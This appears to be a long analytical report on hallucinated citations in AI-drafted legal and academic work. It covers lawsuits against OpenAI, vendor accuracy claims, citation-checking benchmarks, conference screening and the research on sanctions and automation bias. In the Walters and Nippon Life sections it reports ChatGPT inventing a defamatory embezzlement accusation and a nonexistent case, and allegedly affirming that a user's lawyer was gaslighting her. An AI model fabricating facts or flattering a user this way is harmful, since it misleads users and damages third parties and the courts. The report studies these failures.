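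These terms are an agreement between the company and its users. Someone may never have agreed to them but still be falsely accused of a crime in ChatGPT's output, or have to pay a lawyer to answer a motion written by ChatGPT.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an account in which Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

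Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. Goldman quotes her reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. She held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. He knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, he had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings, and the lawsuit he asked about was more recent than the model's training data.

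Cason also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer had argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that such a rule would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. She relied on an expert who said that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors and had warned users about those that remained. Walters did not try to rebut the expert. He had also admitted that he suffered no harm, and any one of these grounds would have defeated his claim.

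Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak for us to learn much from it. He points out that if warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, nobody can win one over something a chatbot made up. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, since a company that large more or less sets the practice itself.

The warnings mattered so much partly because Riehl took them seriously. If he had published the accusation, Walters could have shown real damage, and it would have been harder to argue that no reader could have believed it. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects cases like that to be the real test, and suggests that courts may give warnings less weight as people come to trust AI more. AEI, a Washington think tank, welcomed the ruling because it gives journalists a reason not to rely on AI output.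 If courts follow that reasoning, the duty to check will stay with the user, and the person defamed may have to sue whoever repeated the claim.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

On March 4, 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over the work ChatGPT had done for its opponent. The following account is based on the allegations in its complaint (Nippon Life, 2026).

Graciela Dela Torre had sued Nippon Life over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she could not. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied in February 2025. She then added Nippon Life to another lawsuit. Across the two cases she filed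 more than 80 further papers with ChatGPT's help.

One of them cited *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 decision from South Carolina. Nippon Life's lawyers looked up the volume and page and found unrelated cases about overtime pay and job discrimination. When the lawyers entered the case name into ChatGPT, the response included a claim to know the case and a summary of it.

Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court's process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

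OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with its help, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were proper. Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool. It also alleged that OpenAI knew about the settlement because it monitors users' chats. The judge had not ruled by October 9, when *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) described the dispute.

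Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting to have it both ways by praising ChatGPT's help to litigants while calling it a mere predictor of words. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without intending anything. But a manufacturer can be liable for a tool's dangerous design even though the tool has no intentions. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that design is the real issue, and that the failure lay in what OpenAI built ChatGPT to do, not in a hallucination.

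Nippon Life did not bring a separate product-liability claim. To win its claim over the settlement, it must prove that OpenAI knew of the agreement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it, which is hard to show when the company's software answered her automatically. Its licensing claim relies on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish notes that a 1917 statute barring corporations from providing legal services would have been the more obvious choice.

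A product-liability claim would have its own difficulties. Restrepo and colleagues found no settled doctrine for the failures of AI legal research, though they cite a New York case in which the court let claims about an algorithm's design proceed against ByteDance, TikTok's developer.

The suit is also an imperfect test of who must check citations. The complaint describes only one invented case, *Carr*, and Nippon Life would have had to answer dozens of motions even if every citation in them had been real. A ruling that OpenAI is responsible for the legal papers ChatGPT drafts would presumably cover their citations too, but the judge could decide the case without discussing the citations.

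### What the makers of legal tools promised

Companies that sell AI tools to lawyers promised more than OpenAI did. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares archived versions of the vendors' websites.

| Product | Earlier claim | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | "hallucination-free" linked legal citations (2023–24) | The title of the same post now has "trustworthy" instead, and newer products promise to reduce hallucinations |
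| CoCounsel, under its first owner, Casetext | It "does not make up facts" | Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in 2023, promises to reduce errors and tells users to verify everything |
| Vincent AI, from vLex | It refers only to real cases (until mid-2024) | "Trust but verify" |
| Harvey | LLRX found no promise of error-free output | The company published its own figures on hallucinations in 2024 |

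Stanford researchers tested the leading products in 2024 and found the error range of 17% to 33% that Demir cites. UNC Law Library lists the published version as *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues (*Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025).

That result is now mainly of historical interest. LLRX calls it foolish to cite the study against today's products, which are much better, and notes that the researchers did not test the newest models available at the time. In *Farris*, a lawyer filed misstatements generated by CoCounsel, which shows that such tools were still making errors in 2026, but one case is not enough to establish how often.

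The study also measured something different from what Lexis had advertised. The company's post explained that it did not promise perfection, only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations. A link to a real case helps a lawyer confirm that the case exists, but the answer can still misdescribe it. The company could therefore keep its promise even if its product answered one question in six incorrectly. A busy lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in the post's title could easily miss the distinction.

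One lawyer defended a faulty filing by quoting Lexis's claim to the court, and was fined $3,500. Another said the vendor Eve had assured the lawyer's firm in training sessions that safeguards would minimize hallucinations. Courts have good reason to reject such assurances as an excuse, because a faulty filing harms the client and the opponent whatever the vendor promised. They would be a much better argument in a claim against the vendor, much like the Australian department's claim against Deloitte.

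### Should the maker share the duty?

An AI company can reduce errors for all its users at once. If a tool generates a million legal citations a month and each takes two minutes to look up, users would need more than 33,000 hours a month to check that the cases exist. The company can have software look up the citations before users see them, which also protects the clients and opponents of users who would never have checked. The company can also measure its error rate over millions of answers, while a lawyer sees only a few.

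The user knows what the text is for, but the AI company cannot always tell. The use matters because an invented case does little damage in a classroom exercise but can lose a client's lawsuit if it appears in a brief. Sometimes the conversation makes the likely use plain. Dela Torre, for example, allegedly told ChatGPT about her settlement and asked how to reopen the lawsuit.

Cason was right to worry about making companies pay for every error. They might refuse to answer legal questions altogether, which would most hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer. A duty to take reasonable precautions would be more sensible. If a user asks for a court filing, the company could look up each case and mark any it cannot find. A judge could then ask whether the company had used the precautions available to it, without having to treat the largest company's habits as the standard. Companies that advertise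 a particular level of accuracy should also have to compensate customers who lost money by relying on a false claim.

None of this should excuse the lawyer who signs the filing. If lawyers could pass every sanction on to the vendor, they would have less reason to read the cases they cite, and the vendor's citation lookup would not tell them whether a real case supports their argument. Courts could keep sanctioning lawyers who fail to check, while letting an injured client or opponent sue a careless AI company separately for compensation.

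## Software that checks citations

Lawyers, editors and conference organizers can run a finished document through a separate citation checker, without waiting for AI companies to make their products look up citations before showing an answer. Some checkers only check whether the sources exist. Others use a language model to judge whether a source supports the text, and that model can make mistakes too.

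### How a checker works

Suppose a brief cites "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338", a false citation that Liu and colleagues made up for a test.

| Step | What the software does | Lookup or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Finds the citation, and the sentence or quotation that relies on it | Mostly pattern matching, but pairing sentences with citations takes some judgment |
| Look up | Searches a database for page 1338 of volume 15 | Lookup |
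| Compare | Finds that the case there is *Cinel v. Connick* and flags the mismatch | Lookup, with allowance for abbreviated names |
| Find the quotation | Searches the decision for the quoted words | Text search, with allowance for brackets and omissions |
| Judge support | Reads the cited page and decides whether it backs the claim | Judgment |

CourtListener's free lookup tool checks only whether a cited case exists. According to Hicks, the tool's web page checks one citation at a time, but developers can connect their own software to the tool and check a whole brief at once. To find out whether a later court has overturned a decision, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier cases. Commercial citators come with paid subscriptions, and CourtListener's owner is building a free one.

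Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes an open-source tool that checks whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim it is cited for. Its developers tried it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. The announcement does not report the tool's accuracy.

Many research papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier that a checker can look up. But a reference may lack one or give a false one, so checkers also compare titles, authors and dates. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, searched three databases and scored each match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A reference that scored 80 or more counted as confirmed, so one with a real title, the right year and a completely invented author list would pass.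 The software also rejected some real references. Of 75 that it had classified as hallucinated, 8 turned out to be real when Naser had an AI model with web search recheck them.

### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short excerpts to test how well AI models can do the whole job. A thousand come from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and the team planted errors in half of those excerpts. In the other 300, a language model had stated what a real case decided. The team checked these by hand and found only 42 correct. Across the benchmark, 1,107 of 4,499 citations contain an error.

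The planted errors are of the five types the team had found in real filings. Some citations point to a series of law reports that does not exist, and others pair one case's name with another's number. The team also changed page numbers within the same decision, altered descriptions of what a court had decided, and replaced a word or two in quotations. In one, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions".

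Five models worked through 390 of the excerpts twice, first without search tools. The second time, they could search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and search their text, with a limit of 30 steps per excerpt. The team separately ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Opus 4.8 and similar search tools.

The team measured recall, the share of errors that the checker flags, and precision, the share of its flags that point to real errors. If a document has 100 errors and a checker raises 120 flags, of which 60 are right, the checker's recall is 60% and its precision is 50%.

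| Model | Recall without tools | Recall with tools | Precision without tools | Precision with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | 62.8% | not tested | 76.1% |

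Search tools helped every model find more errors, but three of the five also became less precise. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 with tools caught about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms. Claude Code caught about 63 and raised about 20. A lawyer checking a single brief may prefer GPT-5, because looking up an extra real case does much less harm than filing a fake one. A clerk screening hundreds of briefs might not have time to check so many false alarms. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may well do better.

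GPT-5 with tools found every nonexistent case and every mismatched name. It found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated decisions, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Claude Code was weaker on content, finding 72% of the altered quotations and 66% of the misstated decisions.

GPT-5 also missed errors because it managed its search badly. The team attributed 37% of its misses to reaching the step limit before verifying the citation. It often repeated a search that had already failed. This problem would probably be worse in practice, because the typical excerpt had only two citations, while the longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000.

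### The right case on the wrong page

Wrong page numbers are hard to catch partly because about 20% of the decisions the models opened had no page numbers or no usable text.

Even when models have the text of the cited page, they can miss a wrong citation. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the page text for about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma replaced some with a citation to a different case, and in others changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the substitutions from unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

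In one example, the original citation used page 364 of a decision about disclosures to investors in a Trump casino to support the point that a court must read statements in context. Verma changed the page to 371, which discusses competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a supporting sentence that is not on the page. For about two thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed, its output similarly stated that the page expressly contained the support.

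A lawyer who reads only the model's explanation could easily believe it. The software would be safer if it copied the relevant passage from the decision, so that the lawyer could compare it with the brief. Ordinary text search would also help, because when GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the brief contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time.

Verma then told the models to check for quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. The share of wrong pages they caught in court opinions rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but they also rejected more valid citations. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 73% of wrong pages, up from 60%, but rejected 20% of valid citations, up from 13%.

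A wrong page is only a rough substitute for a misrepresented source. Sometimes the new page also supports the claim, so a model that correctly accepts it is marked wrong. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time on a small sample, so these labeling errors could account for some of the apparent misses, but probably not most.

### Real cases that look fake

Gaps in free databases cause false alarms. The Princeton test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code about 11%.

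The better models checked other sources before deciding whether a citation was real. One brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, which CourtListener did not recognize. GPT-5 searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the same case, and accepted the citation. A court document is reasonable evidence that a 2006 decision exists, but it would be weaker evidence for a recent case, because fabricated citations now appear in court documents too, including the Georgia divorce order that relied on two of them.

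Sometimes a checker cannot tell whether a citation is real. GPT-5 left 33 of the 132 citations undecided. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) criticizes checkers that can only label a reference real or fake, and proposes a middle category for those that need more evidence. This category matters most when a false alarm could lead to a penalty, because a person can look up an undecided citation before anyone accuses the author of inventing it.

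Some flags that looked like false alarms were correct. The models found more than ten human errors in the old briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for the Supreme Court case *Plyler v. Doe*.

### Planted errors and real ones

Liu and colleagues caution that their results may not fully apply to real filings. Their nonexistent citations use invented names for series of law reports, which should make them easier to catch than the plausible fakes ChatGPT writes.

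The developers of CiteAudit, an academic reference checker, tested it and other tools on generated fake references and on fakes found in real papers. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2 caught about 91% of the generated fakes and flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in that test. On references from real papers, it caught 78% of the fakes but also flagged 1,380 of 2,889 genuine references (48%). GPTZero's commercial checker wrongly flagged almost as many. CiteAudit caught all 467 fakes from real papers and wrongly flagged 100 genuine references.

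CiteAudit's developers designed both the test and the winning tool, so an outside comparison would be more convincing. *CiteAudit* (2026) criticizes many rival systems for being proprietary and for reporting results that nobody can reproduce. *HALLMARK* (2026) similarly criticizes the release of checkers without a shared test, and scores them under one procedure.

### When the right source is missing

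In Demir's experiment, text-generating models often picked a wrong account of a case when the right one was missing. Demir also tested decision models, which give a probability for each option and do not write text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong answer in 30% of the questions that had no right one, but it also declined to answer 26% of those that did.

Combining two models worked better. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation for 18.4% of a set of questions, some with a right answer and some without. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed, the rate fell to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the right answer was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

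Whether using the pair is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. If it is *k* times as bad, the total harm per 100 questions, measured in unnecessary reviews, is 18.4*k* + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4*k* + 12.7 for the pair. The pair is better once *k* exceeds about 1.1, and *k* is surely higher than that for a court filing. Still, Demir notes that lawyers have to read every authority they cite, and suggests using disagreements between models to decide which to read most carefully.

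### What is left for a person

In an invented example, a law firm has 1,000 citations to check, and 20 of them are false. Its software catches 84% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False citations | about 17 | about 3 | 20 |
| Good citations | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | about 66 | about 934 | 1,000 |

Only about a quarter of the flags are right, even though the software wrongly flags just one good citation in 20, because 5% of the good citations is still more than all the false ones. If 250 of the 1,000 citations were false, roughly the proportion in the Princeton benchmark, 85% of the same tool's flags would be right. A vendor that tests its product on documents full of errors will therefore report higher precision than customers with fairly clean documents will see.

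Someone at the firm has to look up all 66 flagged citations. At two minutes each, that takes a little over two hours, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000. This person should not delete a citation just because the software flagged it, since 49 of the 66 are good and some may be essential to the argument.

The three false citations among the 934 that passed are harder to deal with because nothing distinguishes them from the others. If errors are independent, a brief with 30 passed citations has about a 10% chance of including at least one false citation. That is much lower than the 45% chance for 30 unchecked citations, but still a serious risk for the person signing the brief. The remaining errors are also likely to be misstated decisions and wrong pages, which the software is worst at catching, so someone who knows the argument still has to read the cited passages.

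### Screening at submission

*The Lancet* runs this kind of software on incoming papers. A few academic conferences do too, and they have described their procedures in more detail.

ICLR (2026), the machine-learning conference, used software to extract the references from its submissions and search for them in several databases and on the web. The software had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. A senior reviewer therefore looked at the flagged references first, and then the program chairs checked every one by hand. At least three people reviewed a flagged submission before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal.

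ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions and rejected 779 for violating its rules, including some for fake references. Its retrospective does not give a separate count for fake references, a false-alarm rate, or an estimate of how many fakes got through, so other conferences cannot tell how well the screening worked. According to Fortune (2026), GPTZero's chief executive said ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions.

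ACL, the language-processing conference, caught many fabricated references only after it had accepted the papers. Reviewers had noticed some earlier, and the organizers had rejected those submissions. The organizers then ran software on the final versions of accepted papers for 2026 and found more than 100 that cited nonexistent work. Human experts confirmed each case, and ACL withdrew its acceptance of the papers, though some authors may already have booked their travel. The conference's executive later decided that the papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

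Running the same check when the papers arrived would have saved the reviewers' time. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of about 300 papers with false references at ACL conferences, recommends that authors run a checker before submitting and that organizers run one afterwards. Authors can then fix an innocent mistake, such as a reference they copied from another paper, before they lose a publication over it.

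Courts seem to be further behind. Walter (2026) proposes that filers submit copies of the cases they cite along with the brief, so that software can check them before the filing enters the record. The copies would also let the software check cases that free databases lack. eCourtDate, which sells software to courts, offers a product that checks the authorities in a filing and sends questionable ones to a person. There seems to be no public report yet of a court screening every filing this way, or of what such screening has caught.

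### Who answers when the checker misses an error

So far, the person who submits a document remains responsible for its citations, even if software has checked them. The lawyer in *Noland* had run his brief through other AI programs to look for errors, and the court still fined him. According to LexBlog (2026), New York's rules require lawyers to verify AI-assisted work independently and keep them fully responsible for its accuracy. A software report that finds no errors is also unlikely to satisfy the Tenth Circuit's rule on human review, which Henderson reported.

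Conferences take the same position. ICLR holds authors ultimately responsible for what a language model produces. ACL expects them to confirm by hand that every source exists and is relevant.

It would be unfair to treat a lawyer who ran a good checker exactly like one who did nothing. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and a recorded lookup of every citation is evidence of some inquiry. That evidence could reasonably reduce the penalty if the checker missed an invented case because of a faulty database record. It should count for much less if the case is real but the brief misstates it, because a lookup doesn't show that anyone read the decision.

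A court or conference that runs its own citation checker should be responsible for the checker's false alarms, because it chose the software and can have a person review the flags before it penalizes anyone. It should not be responsible for the errors the checker misses. If passing the check protected filers from sanctions, they would have less reason to read their sources, and the misstatements that software often misses would be the ones most likely to reach a judge.

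## Which arrangements reduce unchecked reliance

Courts, journals and buyers have tried eight ways to get someone to check AI-written text. The effects of these arrangements are harder to compare than their rules, because hardly anyone has measured how many false citations each one prevents.

| Who must check | When | How a failure comes to light | Penalty | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
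| The lawyer who signs | Before filing | An opponent or judge looks up the cases | Fine, removal from the case or referral | Only counts of lawyers who were caught |
| Supervisors and co-signers | Before they approve or sign | The same, after which the court asks who did what | Fine or referral, often according to each person's role | None in law; larger research teams have fewer fabricated references |
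| Opponents and judges | After filing | They read the cited cases | Usually none for missing a fake, though opponents may lose a claim for fees | Individual catches, with no count of misses |
| Filers who sign a certificate | At filing | As for the signing lawyer | Rejected filing or sanction | None |
| Authors, with journals screening | Before submission and before publication | Database searches, readers and audits | Rejection, correction or retraction | About 85% of fabricated references in a sample of preprints survived into the journal version |
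| All co-authors of a preprint | Before posting | Moderators and complaints | One-year ban from arXiv | None since the ban; about 79% of fabricated references got past moderators before it |
| The seller of the text or tool | Before delivery | The buyer or an outsider notices | Partial refund; liability to others is unsettled | None on whether refunds or lawsuits change practice |
| Automated checkers | Before or at submission | Software flags a citation and a person confirms it | None for the software; the author may face rejection | The best model caught 84% of errors in a benchmark |

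Courts may be getting stricter about lawyers who don't check their opponents' citations. The ABA Journal reports that after *Noland*, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, which were to nonexistent cases. The court said lawyers must do a basic check of the other side's cases when they respond. It did not sanction the lawyer because he had not cited any fake cases himself.

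Only three entries in the last column come from measurements of real documents, all made by Yin's team and all from science. They show how much got past moderators and journals, but not how much worse things would have been without either. The lower rate in larger teams is a correlation. The 84% figure is for software working on test excerpts, and a law firm could own the software without using it. The rest of the support for these arrangements consists of arguments, and some of them are good.

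### Why the number of cases settles little

Judges have drawn their own conclusion from the steady supply of new cases. Liu and colleagues quote courts that raised their penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". But the number of cases on record depends on several things besides deterrence:

recorded cases = *F* × *a* × *e* × *d*

Here *F* is the number of filings, *a* is the share drafted with AI, *e* is the share of AI-drafted filings that reach the court with a false citation, and *d* is the share of those that somebody notices and records. Sanctions are supposed to reduce *e*, which nobody has measured.

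Meanwhile, *a* has grown quickly. Williams cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year. A later survey put organization-wide use at roughly 40% in 2026. Suppose AI-drafted filings grew in proportion to the first survey, and *d* rose from 40% to 60% as judges and opponents learned what to look for. The number of recorded cases would then be 2.8 times as high even if lawyers checked as much as before. If sanctions had halved *e*, the count would still have risen by 39%, making the sanctions appear to have failed.

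Science has a similar problem. According to Yin's team, senior authors whose papers contained fabricated references used to publish much less than their peers but had caught up by 2025. The authors most likely to submit a false reference are therefore writing a larger share of the papers, which would raise the total number of false references even if each author were as careful as before.

The fall in Charlotin's quarterly count during 2026 is also weak evidence that sanctions work. Better models or a change in how many rulings reach the database could explain it. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government in December 2025, when he was adding five or six cases a day, that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much".

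Following individual lawyers after a court has caught them would be more informative. In the 114 American cases that Pfefferkorn studied, five lawyers appeared more than once, one of them four times within 30 days. Some may have filed all their faulty papers before any judge had punished them, so the repeats do not necessarily show that punishment failed. That explanation fits less well with a case described in the New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, where more than half of the fabricated cases reached the court after the defence knew there was a problem.

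### What lawyers say about why they did not check

Many sanctioned lawyers say they had no time, and others say they did not know AI could invent a case. Restrepo and colleagues note that bar guidance issued since 2024 has made the second excuse much weaker. It may still be true in some cases. Williams cites survey results in which nearly half of law firm respondents had no AI policy and most had received no training.

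A third explanation is that lawyers trust someone else, such as a colleague, a client or a legal software company. Drawing on lawyers' accounts in a 404 Media article, Pfefferkorn adds illness and caring for relatives to the pressures on lawyers' time. She points out that all of these led to mistakes long before AI.

Lawyers facing a sanction have a reason to choose a sympathetic explanation, and few would admit to gambling that nobody would check. Their explanations still matter because they call for different remedies. A higher fine cannot influence someone who does not know there is a risk. Training can, but it does not give an overworked lawyer more time, so that lawyer needs a faster way to check citations.

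The high share of small firms among those caught fits the explanation about time, but doesn't prove it. Half of the firms and offices in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices, and a solo lawyer has no colleague to hand a brief to. But as she says, small and solo practices dominate the American profession, so they would make up most of the sample even if they were no more careless than larger firms.

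She also found that the plaintiff's lawyer was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. Plaintiffs' lawyers may check less, or they may more often face opponents who can afford to look up every case.

### Certainty, severity and the cost of checking

NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research agency of the US Justice Department, draws on a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin and concludes that the certainty of being caught is a "vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". But the Death Penalty Information Center quotes Nagin as saying that something distasteful must also follow being caught, though the consequences "need not be draconian".

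This research concerns crime, and a lawyer forgetting to look up a cited case is different from someone deciding whether to steal a car. The findings are still a reason to doubt that courts can make up for rare detection with heavier fines.

When fines are small, checking often costs a lawyer more than the expected fine for skipping it, as the earlier calculation for the lawyer who signs showed. We can use another invented example to compare ways to change that. Suppose checking the 30 citations in a draft takes $900 of the lawyer's time. The draft has a 20% chance of containing a false citation, a false citation has a 50% chance of being caught, and the fine is $2,500. If the lawyer skips the check, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × $2,500 = $250, which is $650 less than the cost of checking.

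| Situation | Expected fine without a check | Cost of checking | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $250 | $900 | No |
| Detection rises from 50% to 95% | $475 | $900 | No |
| Checking becomes cheaper, detection stays at 50% | $250 | $150 | Yes |
| The fine rises to $15,500, detection stays at 50% | $1,550 | $900 | Yes |

At the usual fine, cutting the cost of the check makes it worthwhile even if detection stays the same, while nearly perfect detection alone does not. In theory, a much larger fine would also work. Bloomberg Government reports that a federal court in Oregon imposed the $15,500 fine in December 2025 on a lawyer it considered insufficiently candid and apologetic. Earlier that year, a New York judge had put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. Pfefferkorn told the same outlet that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

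The criminology suggests that people respond differently to a doubled fine and a doubled chance of detection, although the arithmetic treats them as equivalent. The table also leaves out a drawback of very large fines. Legalytics, in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recently resolved cases and describes how a lawyer's decision to correct the error or deflect blame can determine whether the matter ends with a warning or a suspension. If the fine were ruinous either way, lawyers would have less reason to admit the error.

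The example also omits reputation, professional discipline, harm to clients and the lawyer's conscience, any of which could reverse the result. If being caught also costs the lawyer $10,000 in lost business, the expected loss rises by $1,000, to $1,250, and checking pays from the start. Harm to others can justify the check even when the lawyer would save money by skipping it. If a false citation costs the client, the opponent and the court a total of $6,000, the average harm per unchecked draft is $1,200. Many lawyers check simply because they think it is their job.

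A cheap software check can weaken a lawyer's incentive to read the cases. Suppose the $150 buys a check that catches 84% of the errors, cutting the expected fine from $250 to $40. Reading the cases for several hours would then save the lawyer only $40 in expected fines, and the remaining errors would mostly be the misstatements that software is worst at finding. A court that provides or requires software therefore still needs to give someone another reason to read the cases.

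### Does accountability make people check?

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied a similar problem in aviation called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked on a simplified flight simulator. Half had a computerized aid that announced events they had to respond to, but it failed to announce six of the 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.18.

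The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted the aid and the experimenter had told them these were always accurate. They knew the aid made mistakes and even thought it less reliable than it was. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors. The aid was still useful overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

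Holding people accountable sometimes reduces these errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer of them when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

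In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more, but the researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the results, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

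Lawyers resemble the pilots more than the students, since they are trained professionals who already answer for their work. An additional formal duty may therefore add little. The experiments support making people answer for accuracy in particular, as a court does when it asks lawyers how they verified each citation.

### Orders, reminders and a second person

Skitka's second experiment tested something close to the rules that courts have adopted. It used the same simulator with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, much as a certificate reminds a filer to check. The students also received one of three kinds of training.

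| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make two particular errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the third kind of training made a statistically reliable difference. The order to check, the word "Verify" and a second crew member did not. Even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced the number of events students missed when the aid gave no alert.

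Adding a second student did not help, which is evidence against the idea that more signers mean more checking. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in hiring, describes the usual explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share with a colleague or a machine. However, the second student in each of Skitka's pairs was also distracted by multiplication problems, and a busy senior partner may be similarly distracted.

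The students had no licence to lose and had seconds to react while steering, whereas a lawyer usually has days. But the students only had to glance at another part of the screen to check, and they often didn't. That suggests lack of time is only part of the reason people accept a machine's output without checking it.

### Warnings, pauses and links to sources

Recent experiments on reliance use chatbots rather than flight simulators. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as choosing a car or making a diagnosis. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not.

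Showing sources worked better. People relied less on wrong answers when the answer came with citations they could open, or when it contained a noticeable inconsistency. An explanation without sources made people rely more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Blanchard and colleagues think sources help by making answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete. Telling people where a system tends to fail also helped them find its errors in three kinds of task, which agrees with Skitka's result on training.

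All 18 studies looked at whether people relied on the answer, but only six looked at whether they verified it. Someone who rejects a wrong answer may have checked it, or may just distrust chatbots. The difference matters to a court because a lawyer who distrusts AI and guesses which citations are false will delete some real ones and keep some false ones.

The largest recent experiment has the same limitation, because it measured people's opinions of an answer, not whether they opened a source. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 people saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some also saw a confidence rating, some saw information about sources, and some saw neither. The additions slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answer was, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer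 was correct.

In interviews for the same project, one person took a high confidence rating to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer, so they didn't need to. A green tick beside a citation in a legal research tool could easily mislead a lawyer in the same way if it means only that the case exists.

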